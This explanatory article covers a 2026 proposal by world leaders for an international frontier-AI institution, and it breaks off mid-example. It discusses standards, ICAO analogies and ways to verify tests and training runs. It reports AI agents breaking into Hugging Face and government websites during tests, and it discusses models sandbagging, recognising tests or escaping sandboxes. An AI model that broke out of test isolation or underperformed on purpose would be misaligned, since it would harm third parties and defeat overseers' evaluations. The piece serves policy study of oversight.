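# The international institution for frontier AI proposed by world leaders in September 2026

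## What the leaders asked for in September 2026

The international institution for frontier AI is a proposed body that would set standards for the most capable AI models, make it possible to verify claims about them, and convene governments when the models reach certain levels of ability. Leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the President of the European Commission proposed it on 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. Their joint statement, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests. In the third, which is one sentence long, the signatories ask UN members to start from existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

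Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call, which proposes only to "explore" an institution. No such institution exists. The signatories gave it no charter, budget, headquarters or power to punish anyone, and they set no date for states to report back. Signing the statement places no legal obligation on a country. Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, partly conceded these limits when the broadcaster NRK asked him what an appeal changes. He said governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they have, because frontier research is concentrated in a few companies in a few countries. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports the exchange.

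A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Such a model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks on its own. A program that only reads X-rays is not a frontier model, even if it reads them very well. The boundary moves as models improve, and the Call does not fix it with a definition. Governments had already used the word "frontier" for some years. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 uses it throughout and, in the text that IT-Online reprinted, sets out an agenda for its signatories to identify the shared risks of frontier AI and build policies to address them.

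### The incidents and warnings behind it

The leaders write in their preamble that capable AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They don't name any company or model. The best-known such case is the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that AI agents, which are models that act on computers through a series of steps, broke into the company in the summer of 2026 during an OpenAI test. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. He adds that a UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned, on the day the Call appeared, that current safeguards were "unravelling".

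Testing a model's hacking skill can do damage. Developers measure this skill by giving the model systems to attack, which is safe only as long as those systems are imitations and the model can't reach any others. If the isolation fails, the model can attack strangers' computers in the same way.

Another case became public only after the leaders had published their proposal. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into the websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). The public did not know about the breach for months, which bears on what the leaders ask of governments about sharing incident reports.

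The leaders also appeal to warnings by "leading scientists and executives". Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* ("AI warnings have made Støre call abroad", 2026) indicates which ones reached him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had written on X that he thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had each warned about where development was heading. Støre argued that if three heads of defence companies had said they were losing control of what they made, governments would have stepped in.

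The warnings may not change what the companies do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* presents the view of Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, that competing incentives within the industry could make a slowdown unlikely. This gives governments a reason to act, but also to expect resistance.

The wording of the Call seems to draw on an earlier warning from employees of frontier AI companies. In July 2026 these employees, 1,386 of them by the later count, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* says that to realise AI's potential, industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". A sentence in the Call opens in nearly the same words and ends with "must act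 now". Both texts then address emerging risks and "strengthen oversight". The similarity looks too close to be chance, although it is only an inference that the drafters used the employees' statement.

In the Call, the leaders do not ask anyone to slow down or prepare to slow down, which is the employees' central idea. This is consistent with Stubb's remarks in the Norwegian press release quoted by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen. He said the world can compete, cooperate or put the brakes on development, and that he prefers cooperation. Støre's position is a little closer to the employees'. He said at the launch that the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people keep control, but the joint text does not include this.

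### A text written in about a week

Støre and Stubb agreed during a European leaders' dinner about the Arctic in Rovaniemi, northern Finland, to front the appeal. The dinner was about a week before publication, Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB (*Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll*, Digi.no, 2026). A hectic week of phone calls followed. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in."

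A statement that heads of government from Canada to Kazakhstan can accept by telephone within a week is unlikely to settle who inspects whom. Asked who would take the matter forward, Støre said that he would not conclude on that yet, and that time would show whether it should happen within the UN or more regionally. The third request is therefore probably vague because nobody had made these decisions, not because the drafters were withholding a detailed plan.

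### The requests to companies and to governments

The leaders first ask companies to develop "transparent safety protocols" that include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous capabilities and faulty safeguards before anyone releases it or puts it to use. A tester might check whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in a program, or whether a user can persuade it to help with a poison after it refuses. Independent evaluation is testing by qualified people outside the developer, who the leaders say should have "sufficient access to assess risks". An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product learns less than one who can also test the model with its safeguards off, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out.

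"Mandatory" is harder to interpret because the leaders address this request to companies, not legislatures. A company can make a test compulsory for its own staff, but it can also drop the rule next year, and people don't usually call such a rule mandatory. The wording doesn't make clear whether the leaders wanted strict internal rules, or wanted governments to require the tests and put the demand under the wrong heading.

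The two initiators' own summaries of the Call differ, so they do little to clarify it. Støre told NTB that companies must have routines for internal control and internal inspection, and must be able to stop development that could be dangerous and warn of it. Internal inspection differs from evaluation by outsiders, and the Call does not mention stopping. The Finnish press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists safety protocols, mandatory testing and independent evaluation. It also adds independent auditing, although the word "auditing" does not appear in the joint text.

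This remedy also fits poorly with the incidents that prompted it. The Hugging Face hack happened during a test, so a duty to test before release would not have prevented it. Such a duty might even lead people to set capable models to attack things more often. A rule about how securely to isolate a model during testing would have helped. A sensible "safety protocol" would contain such a rule, but the leaders do not mention it.

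The leaders' second request is to governments and regional organisations such as the European Union. The leaders want them to "further develop and coordinate common standards". A standard here is a written requirement or method for developers or states to follow, and it is binding only if a law or treaty makes it so. The leaders also want them to strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and to ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and evaluation they can trust.

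Incident reporting is the most concrete item in the Call and has the most visible support from industry. Two days after publication, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council and, by Aguirre's account, asked for better disclosure of incidents and common standards for testing models. The leaders did not say who would receive the reports, what makes an incident serious, or whether a government must pass on what a company tells it in confidence.

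The part about access for all regions responds to the leaders' promise in the preamble that stronger oversight will not widen the gap between countries in sharing AI's benefits. Shared expertise may be the main benefit for a government that has no frontier developer on its territory and few people who could evaluate a model. Some of the signatories are presumably in that position, and the promise probably helped persuade them to sign.

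### The request to UN member states

The third request reads smoothly, and each of its phrases commits the signatories to less than a quick reading suggests.

The leaders address their request to "UN member states", meaning governments. They do not ask the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to draft a plan, or the General Assembly to vote on one. Guterres welcomed the initiative when Støre telephoned him, but the request gives his office no task.

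The leaders then ask states to build on existing international mechanisms and to explore creating an institution. States could do one without the other, so a group of governments that only strengthened an existing arrangement would have met half of the request. The leaders do not name the mechanisms, or the "recently launched initiatives" that they welcome a line earlier. Two possible candidates are the Global Digital Compact and a planned Global Dialogue on AI Governance. António Costa, President of the European Council, told the General Assembly the same week that the UN should play a central role in setting global standards through them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). Costa did not sign the Call, so his speech shows what a European politician might mean by the phrase, but not what the drafters meant.

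Governments could fully meet the request to "explore creating" a new body by holding a conference, commissioning a study of the options, and deciding after reading it that the body would cost too much and achieve too little.

The leaders asked for an institution that can set standards. This overlaps with their second request, which is for governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate standards. Governments might prepare standards and the institution adopt them, but the leaders do not say how the two requests fit together.

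It should also "enable verification". Verification is the gathering of evidence that lets others check whether a developer or a state keeps a rule. Enabling verification is broader than performing it. A body that sends its own inspectors into data centres would enable verification, but so would a small office that publishes agreed test methods and leaves national experts to apply them. These two institutions would differ greatly in their costs and their chances of winning consent.

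Last, it should "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is an agreed level of measured ability at which a duty or a meeting follows. The leaders give no examples. The British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* provides one from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where ministers recognised that severe risks could follow if frontier AI became able to give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. The ministers named a worrying ability but did not set the score on a particular test at which states must meet.

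The power to convene states would let the institution call a meeting and nothing more. The leaders do not specify what the states would decide once they had met, what majority they would need, or whether the model's developer would have to wait for them. Convening is the last function listed, and no function includes enforcement, meaning the power to impose a penalty or a prohibition on a developer or state that breaks a rule. Støre compared the matter to nuclear technology and the International Atomic Energy Agency in his interview with NTB, but the joint text does not include that comparison.

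The leaders ask for little compared with campaigners that week, who demanded several measures that have no counterpart in the Call. Aguirre wanted every country to license AI companies before they develop a system and again before they release it, to make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market. In *We must pressure AI companies*, the Future of Life Institute's direct reply to the Call, Brakel (2026) pressed for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

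### How others reported the third request

Many reports gave the proposed institution more power than the leaders did. The largest addition was the verb "enforce", which does not occur in the Call. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), which follows a report by Al Jazeera, describes the leaders as exploring a body to "set and enforce standards". Finance.ua's Ukrainian headline, *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*, says that twenty countries demand the creation of a global regulator. The Call only invites exploration of an institution that it leaves undefined, whereas a regulator would have authority over companies. Zeff and colleagues were more accurate in writing "suggested", but they described the proposal as a "global supervisory regime".

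The term "UN-backed", in the headline of Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), is a more forgivable error, because the leaders address UN member states and published during the UN's most visible week. But they did not write that the United Nations would found, fund or house the institution, and Støre would not commit to the UN framework even on the day of the launch.

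The word "binding" is easier to defend. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP story published by The Jakarta Post, opens with leaders who "urged binding safety measures". The word "mandatory" gives this some support, but it describes the tests that companies should run, not the institution or its standards.

The summary that NTB supplied to NRK, which Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen print as a fact box, is accurate almost to the end. It correctly describes member states looking into the possibility of an institution that builds on existing mechanisms and makes verification possible. But it then describes the institution summoning states that cross the limits (*innkalle stater som krysser grensene som er satt*). In the English text, the leaders write only that the thresholds "are crossed", without saying by whom. The natural candidate is a model, or the company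 that trained it.

The two versions describe different powers. If a company's new model passed an agreed level of skill at breaking into computer networks, the institution described in the Call would bring governments together to discuss it without accusing anyone, because reaching that level need not break any rule. Under NTB's wording, the government of the country where the company is located would have to come and answer for the breach of a limit. That presupposes a prohibition, a finding that someone broke it, and a way to make a reluctant state attend. A state willing to accept the first arrangement might therefore refuse the second.

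In the Finnish press release, Stubb, one of the initiators, goes further than the Call. He encourages UN member states to take action so that the world would have international bodies, in the plural, able to set standards, follow their verification and call states together when AI performance passes certain thresholds. The part about calling states together matches the Call. But "take action so that we would have" is stronger than the Call's "explore creating", and following or monitoring verification is a more definite job than enabling it, which is the Call's wording. The other signatories agreed only to the joint text, so the press release is a guide to Stubb's own hopes.

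### Who signed

Twenty-two people signed the Call at its launch. One was Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, and the other twenty-one represented twenty countries: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Canada and Australia. Finland signed twice, through Stubb and its prime minister, Petteri Orpo. Most countries signed through a president or head of government, but Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The Emirati foreign minister is also deputy prime minister.

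Pajhwok's report lists "the European Union" among the supporters, which is imprecise because von der Leyen speaks for the Commission and only eight of the Union's twenty-seven member states signed for themselves. Sweden is missing from the Nordic group, and no Latin American country is represented. Of the G7, the club of large industrial democracies, only Canada and Germany are represented. China is also absent. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the United States sees no need for global controls, while China does not oppose oversight within the UN.

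Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the Seoul statement of 2024, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and India. Only nine of the twenty-seven also back the Call. The other eleven countries that back it, including both initiators, had not signed the Seoul statement in their own name.

The statement remains open for further endorsements, and within days sources gave different totals. In *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, Stanciuc (2026) counts 21 countries and the Commission in the version the Dutch government released on 22 September. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) has 21 in its headline and 22 in its web address. Aguirre wrote of 22 countries on 24 September.

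One or two late signatures would explain the higher counts, and so would a counting error. The list has twenty-two names but only twenty countries, because von der Leyen does not represent a country and Finland appears twice. Someone who left out von der Leyen but missed the repetition would count twenty-one, and someone who counted every name would get twenty-two. The launch list and the Finnish press release both give twenty countries, which is the safer figure unless someone can name the twenty-first.

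Emmanuel Macron is not on the launch list, and Stanciuc puts France among the countries that had not signed by the following day, along with Britain, Japan and India. Readers of Zeff and colleagues could easily conclude that he had signed, because they describe an alliance emerging between the leaders of Canada, France and Norway. They also report that Carney and Macron discussed AI regulation on the islands of St. Pierre and Miquelon at about the time Støre was gathering names. Støre told NTB that the G7, under French leadership, was working on ideas for taking the matter further, and pointed out that an agreement there would bring in the United States. France could therefore be active on the question without having endorsed this text.

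Britain has since moved closer to Norway on AI, though apparently not to the Call. On 12 November 2026 the two governments signed a statement of intent, published as the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Micaelsen, who had defended the appeal on NRK in September, signed for Norway. The ministers plan to share methods for testing and evaluating advanced models and to make international AI governance "more complementary and interoperable". The statement mentions neither the Call nor an international institution. Because Britain is outside the Call, a bilateral statement with it would probably not mention the Call anyway, so the omission is weak evidence that Norway has lost interest.

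## Setting safety standards

The leaders want an institution "able to set standards" but do not describe a standard. A usable standard for frontier AI has to specify which developers or models it covers, which risks they must test for and how, which results stop a release, and what the developer must disclose. Governments and companies have already written texts that cover some of these points, and an international body could adopt one of them. It would be harder to get many states to apply the text in roughly the same way, which states have been trying to do in civil aviation for about eighty years.

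### What a standard contains

The most detailed text is the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It is for developers of models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to carry this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer that signs the chapter must examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyber-attacks; loss of human control over the model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

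According to the chapter, testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they must push it as hard as a plausible attacker would. They must also reduce the chance that the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Samwald and colleagues think at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model that counts as safe, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it lets a signatory release a powerful new model that no outsider has tested.

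A signatory may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. But each signatory decides for itself what risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of capability for each of the four dangers, explains how it will use them, and adds a safety margin. Two companies could therefore get the same score on the same biology test and make opposite decisions without either necessarily breaking the code. An international standard that copied this rule would make testing more uniform but leave the release decision with the companies.

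Before release, the developer must send a report to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models. The report contains the developer's reasons for proceeding, all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test. Confidentiality rules cover this report, but independent evaluators who examine a model already on the market can publish their findings. The developer cannot normally delay publication for more than 30 business days.

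Under the chapter, signatories should also keep unreleased models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) so that the models cannot copy themselves out. The leaders' Call does not cover isolating models.

### Which texts already apply

The code is voluntary, but it covers duties that are legally binding under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). According to the Commission, the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but did not delay these duties. Following the code is a simpler way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act, though it is not conclusive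 proof. A developer that refuses to sign must show compliance by other means.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

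The EU's AI Office has only begun to use its powers under the AI Act. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice". The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. An international body that adopted the Act's wording would face the same uncertainty.

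Sixteen developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, separately from the ministers' statement, and others joined later. They promised to publish how they define an intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below that level. The commitments have no legal force, but Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which are both missing from the EU list, made them.

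The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems in October 2023. The code, which is also voluntary, includes internal and independent external testing. Since 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has collected companies' reports on how they follow it. The reports make practices easier to compare, but they are weak evidence because the companies are describing themselves.

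ISO, the body behind many industrial standards, wrote its main AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how they correct mistakes. Any organisation that makes or uses AI can adopt it, and an auditor can certify a company against it. Certification is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The standard doesn't limit what a model may be able to do, so a certified company could still release one that helps people make weapons.

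The EU chapter is the only one of these texts detailed enough for an outsider to check a frontier developer against it line by line. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it might indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. That seems right as far as the drafting goes, but Chinese developers and Meta have not accepted even the voluntary version, and the text would be only another promise without the AI Act to back it.

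### How aviation turns a text into practice

Four days before the leaders published the Call, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, as Lee (2026) reports in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. Her prime minister then signed the Call. The comparison is useful because the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, sets common rules but leaves regulation to states, which certify aircraft and license pilots. ICAO works under the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty, and manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

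ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that ideas for new rules come from several sources, including accident investigations. Experts from governments and industry prepare a draft. According to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, a technical commission then reviews the draft, sends it to states and industry for comment, and revises it for the Council. The Council has 36 member states and needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a rule. The whole process takes about two years.

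According to *ICAO Amendment Process*, an adopted rule takes effect unless a majority of all member states object, which has never happened. A state that ratified the convention decades ago can therefore acquire new duties without ratifying them.

A state can decline an ICAO standard if it finds the standard impracticable or prefers its own rule, but it must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO must tell the other states. This duty covers "standards", which ICAO considers necessary for the safety or regularity of international air navigation, but not "recommended practices", which ICAO considers desirable and states only try to follow.

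States have been bad at notifying ICAO of differences between their own rules and its standards. More than 70 per cent lack an effective system for doing so, according to GlobalSpec's summary of an ICAO manual. In 2013 the ICAO Council admitted, in *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, that in some instances differences had taken an average of 22 months to appear in print after a rule became applicable. In the meantime, other states could easily have assumed that everyone was following the rule.

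Audits are the remedy for states that falsely claim to comply. ICAO's auditors assess whether a government can supervise its own aviation industry, according to ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, and ICAO publishes each country's score in *Safety Audit Results*. At the end of 2024 the overall average was 67.71 per cent, by ICAO's figures. States scored 63.21 per cent on having qualified technical staff and 56.05 per cent on investigating accidents. The overall average rose to 69 per cent in 2025, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*.

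Even with a score of about two-thirds after eighty years, states have a strong reason to keep trying. The convention obliges them to accept each other's certificates of airworthiness only if the certifying state's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum, so a government that neglects the standards risks having its airlines turned away abroad. AI models currently have no equivalent of a landing permit, and a user in Nairobi can use a model in California without Kenya having accepted a certificate for it.

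### One rule, from draft to audit

Suppose the proposed institution followed the same procedure for a rule requiring independent evaluators to test frontier models for cyber and biological risks before developers release them.

The sentence does not require anyone to act on the results, so a developer could commission the tests, learn that its model can help an amateur culture a dangerous virus, and release it the next day. It also does not define release, so a company could run the model internally for months, with access to the company's networks, before offering it to customers. The drafters would therefore need a second clause that makes release depend on the results, and they would have to decide whether internal use counts as release. They would also have to address the rule to states, as ICAO does, and require each government to ensure that developers on its territory comply.

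They would then divide the material between a standard and a manual. The standard would require testing by independent evaluators who have the access they need. The manual would describe the tests, such as breaking into a practice network or answering a laboratory worker's questions about a failed experiment. The institution could change the manual as models improved without revising the standard.

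If the institution kept ICAO's practice, states and industry would get at least three months to comment, and a proposal made in early 2027 would be adopted in about March 2029. ICAO's rules usually start to apply eight months after adoption, which would mean about November 2029, and developers would have released many models by then.

After a standard is adopted, some governments would give notice that their own rules differ from it. One might exempt models that its military uses. Another might let a developer's own staff run the biological tests to keep the information from outsiders. In aviation, such an exemption does limited damage because each state is responsible for only part of the world's aircraft. Frontier AI is far more concentrated, so the United States could exempt most of the leading models with a single notice. The duty to notify would at least make the exemption public, and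 other governments could respond to it.

Finally, auditors would visit governments. They would not test models themselves, but would check whether the country had passed the necessary law, whether it employed anyone able to understand a test report, and whether officials had ever delayed a release because of one. ICAO trains its auditors to tell whether a process exists only on paper, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). The same publication reports just 20 audit activities in 2025, or roughly one visit every ten years for each of ICAO's 193 member states. At the same cost, an AI institution could audit countries every year, because it could concentrate on the few that host frontier developers.

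### Whether the tests are good enough

Some people would object that tests should not become an international standard before scientists know what they measure. This objection has considerable merit. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points to great uncertainty about how to measure dangerous properties, and even about which properties should cause alarm. A model often performs better with more time to think, so a tester who allows too little time will underrate it. The EU drafters also concede the problem. They repeatedly require "state-of-the-art" methods without specifying them, and they call the search for effective methods an "evolving challenge".

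A bad standard could do harm if a model earned a certificate merely by hiding its abilities. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is weak evidence of safety, because the tester may have asked the wrong questions or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities is much better evidence than a low one. If a model breaks into a realistic practice network, it has that ability, whatever the scientific standing of the test. An early standard could therefore block a release after a dangerous result until the developer had dealt with the problem, without treating a reassuring result as enough to permit release. The institution could also standardise testing conditions before it agreed on any pass mark. Qualified testers, enough time, a full report and access to a version of the model without safeguards are useful under almost any interpretation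 of the scores.

In a 2022 paper to ICAO's assembly, the United States suggested issuing some new aviation rules first as recommended practices and turning them into standards after more study. Independent testing for biological risk could start the same way, but states would have no duty to follow the recommendation. Experts who reviewed ICAO's audit programme warned in the *GEUSR recommendation* that auditors should not treat recommended practices as requirements.

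The immaturity of the science is therefore a good reason not to set an international pass mark, but it does little to weaken the case for requiring developers to let competent outsiders test their models.

### Whether a treaty body can keep up

The timetable in the example suggests another objection, that AI changes too fast for this sort of procedure. ICAO's record supports it. The American paper of 2022 criticized some deadlines as unachievable from the outset, including one for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders. A recorder is simple to specify compared with a test of whether a model can plan a cyber-attack.

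ICAO has found ways to limit the delay. Its policy is to keep standards broad and stable, and to put technical specifications in separate documents where possible. The Council can approve those specifications without consulting the member states once experts have properly verified them, and it can also skip consultation on an urgent standard. The EU's references to the state of the art have a similar effect, since they require developers to improve their tests without the rules being amended.

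This answers most of the objection but moves power to whoever writes the manual. A government might agree to "independent testing for cyber risks" and find a year later that a technical committee had chosen a test the country's leading AI company was sure to fail. Because frontier models have military and commercial value, large states would probably demand a say over the manual too, which would bring back some of the delay. A reasonable compromise would let the committee change test methods quickly but require governments to approve any change to who must comply or what stops a release.

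### Models or companies

A standard's definition of who must comply is the part most likely to become outdated. For example, SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, costing over $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it that September, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that gained much of its ability by reasoning for longer before it answered. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

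Ball and Ramakrishnan use this case to argue that rules should cover large AI developers, whatever the size of their models. A company might come under the rules once its yearly spending on AI research, or on computing, passed a set amount. Regulators would then not have to decide whether to count the computation that produced artificial training data, or whether to count computation twice when a training run fails and restarts. If the rules instead set a limit on training computation, developers would have reason to choose the counting method that kept a model just below it.

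The company-based approach also covers what companies do before they have a finished model to test. Dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, and some risks, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system, are not properties of a model.

A rule based on spending can miss small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan could reasonably assume in 2025 that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and came from five to ten American firms. But the cost of matching a given level of ability tends to fall. A firm that cheaply reproduced the previous year's most dangerous model would escape the rule, even though its model could help someone make an equally deadly virus. Governments might also find it hard to measure the spending of a state laboratory, or of a company that had split its research among subsidiaries.

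The two authors would keep model-based rules, and an international standard would need both kinds of rule. A company's spending could determine whether it has permanent duties to isolate its experiments, protect its models from theft and report accidents. The duty to test before release could apply to any model with dangerous abilities, including one from a small firm. If such rules had existed in the summer of 2026, the permanent duties would have applied to OpenAI during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, whether or not it planned to release the models involved.

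## Verifying that the standards are kept

A government that makes its own developers test and wait will want evidence that other governments are doing the same. In a July 2026 letter, staff at the frontier companies also called for tools that, in the words of Fortune (2026), "can verify a slowdown is actually happening". In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders ask for an institution that can "enable verification", but they do not say what would be verified.

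If states adopted a standard that required independent testing before release, they would want to know whether a developer ran the tests, whether the model it put into use is the one it tested, and whether anyone trained a large model without declaring it. Documents and interviews can largely establish whether the tests took place. An undeclared training run is much harder to rule out, because it may happen in a building that no inspector knows about.

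*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explains in detail how states could check compliance. It separates whether a developer's declarations are true and within the rules from whether they are complete. Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest check, so a regime that tested models very well but did not search for hidden data centres would be easy to evade.

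### Whether the developer ran the tests

The developer declares which version of the model it tested, who ran the tests, the conditions and the results. National officials could collect the logs and the evaluators' report, and international inspectors could watch some tests or repeat a random sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that self-reporting is possible immediately but gives very little confidence on its own. It suggests that inspectors could observe the evaluations alongside the developer's researchers until secure technology exists.

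A developer that wanted to cheat could run every required test badly, for example by giving the model too little time or too few tools, and then submit accurate records of the results. This would be less risky than inventing results, because colleagues would know about the invention and a repeated test would give a different score. An inspector who repeated the weak test in the same way would get the same low score. A model can also score low without any cheating by the company, if it recognises a test and holds back. Outside evaluators therefore need to design some of the tests themselves, which takes more access than reading the developer's paperwork.

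### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A developer can identify a model by its hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Changing even one weight changes the hash. An evaluator records the hash of the tested model, and an inspector later compares it with the hash of the model that serves customers. The hash doesn't reveal the weights to either of them. But a dishonest developer could calculate the hash from the tested file while serving customers a different model.

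Secure hardware could close this gap. A "trusted execution environment" is a sealed part of a chip that runs only agreed code and signs a statement of what it ran. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), an auditor could use such statements to check, without seeing the weights, that an answer came from a particular model. This check fails if the developer controls the whole system that issues the statements. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method needed one to four more years of work. At that time, Nvidia's version ran only on single-chip set-ups.

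Model substitution already happens in ordinary commerce. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. At 11 of them, the answers were statistically incompatible with the weights Meta published. A smaller or compressed model is cheaper to run, so a company may have reason to swap models even with no safety rule to evade.

Comparing answers is difficult because the same model can answer the same question differently. *DiFR* (2025) mentions an experiment in which a Qwen model given the same input 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different outputs. The method in *DiFR* allows for this variation. A verifier replays a query on a trusted copy of the model and measures how far the service's answer differs from the copy's. This can detect a heavily compressed model almost perfectly within 300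 tokens (words or pieces of words). Anyone can do this today for models with published weights.

If a model is secret, the verifier would have no trusted copy to run. The developer could commit to one set of weights and supply a mathematical proof that its answers came from them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes such a protocol, which should also reveal whether the developer has swapped in a version without safety training. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the developer records intermediate results as the model runs, and the customer recalculates selected parts inside secure hardware.

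Even honest developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release, so its hash would no longer match, though the change may be harmless. A standard would have to specify how large a change requires a new test. None of these checks on a public service would reveal an untested model that the company used only internally.

### Whether anyone trained a large model in secret

The owners of large clusters would declare how many chips they have, where the chips are and what they ran on each cluster. For a training run, they would also keep the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at intervals. A verifier could take one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training on trusted machines, and check whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy. Repeating a few random stretches takes much less computing than repeating the whole run.

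The verifier would then compare the work it had confirmed with the work the chips could have done. If the difference was too small for a forbidden run, the site would pass. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

For example, suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. The chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that speed:

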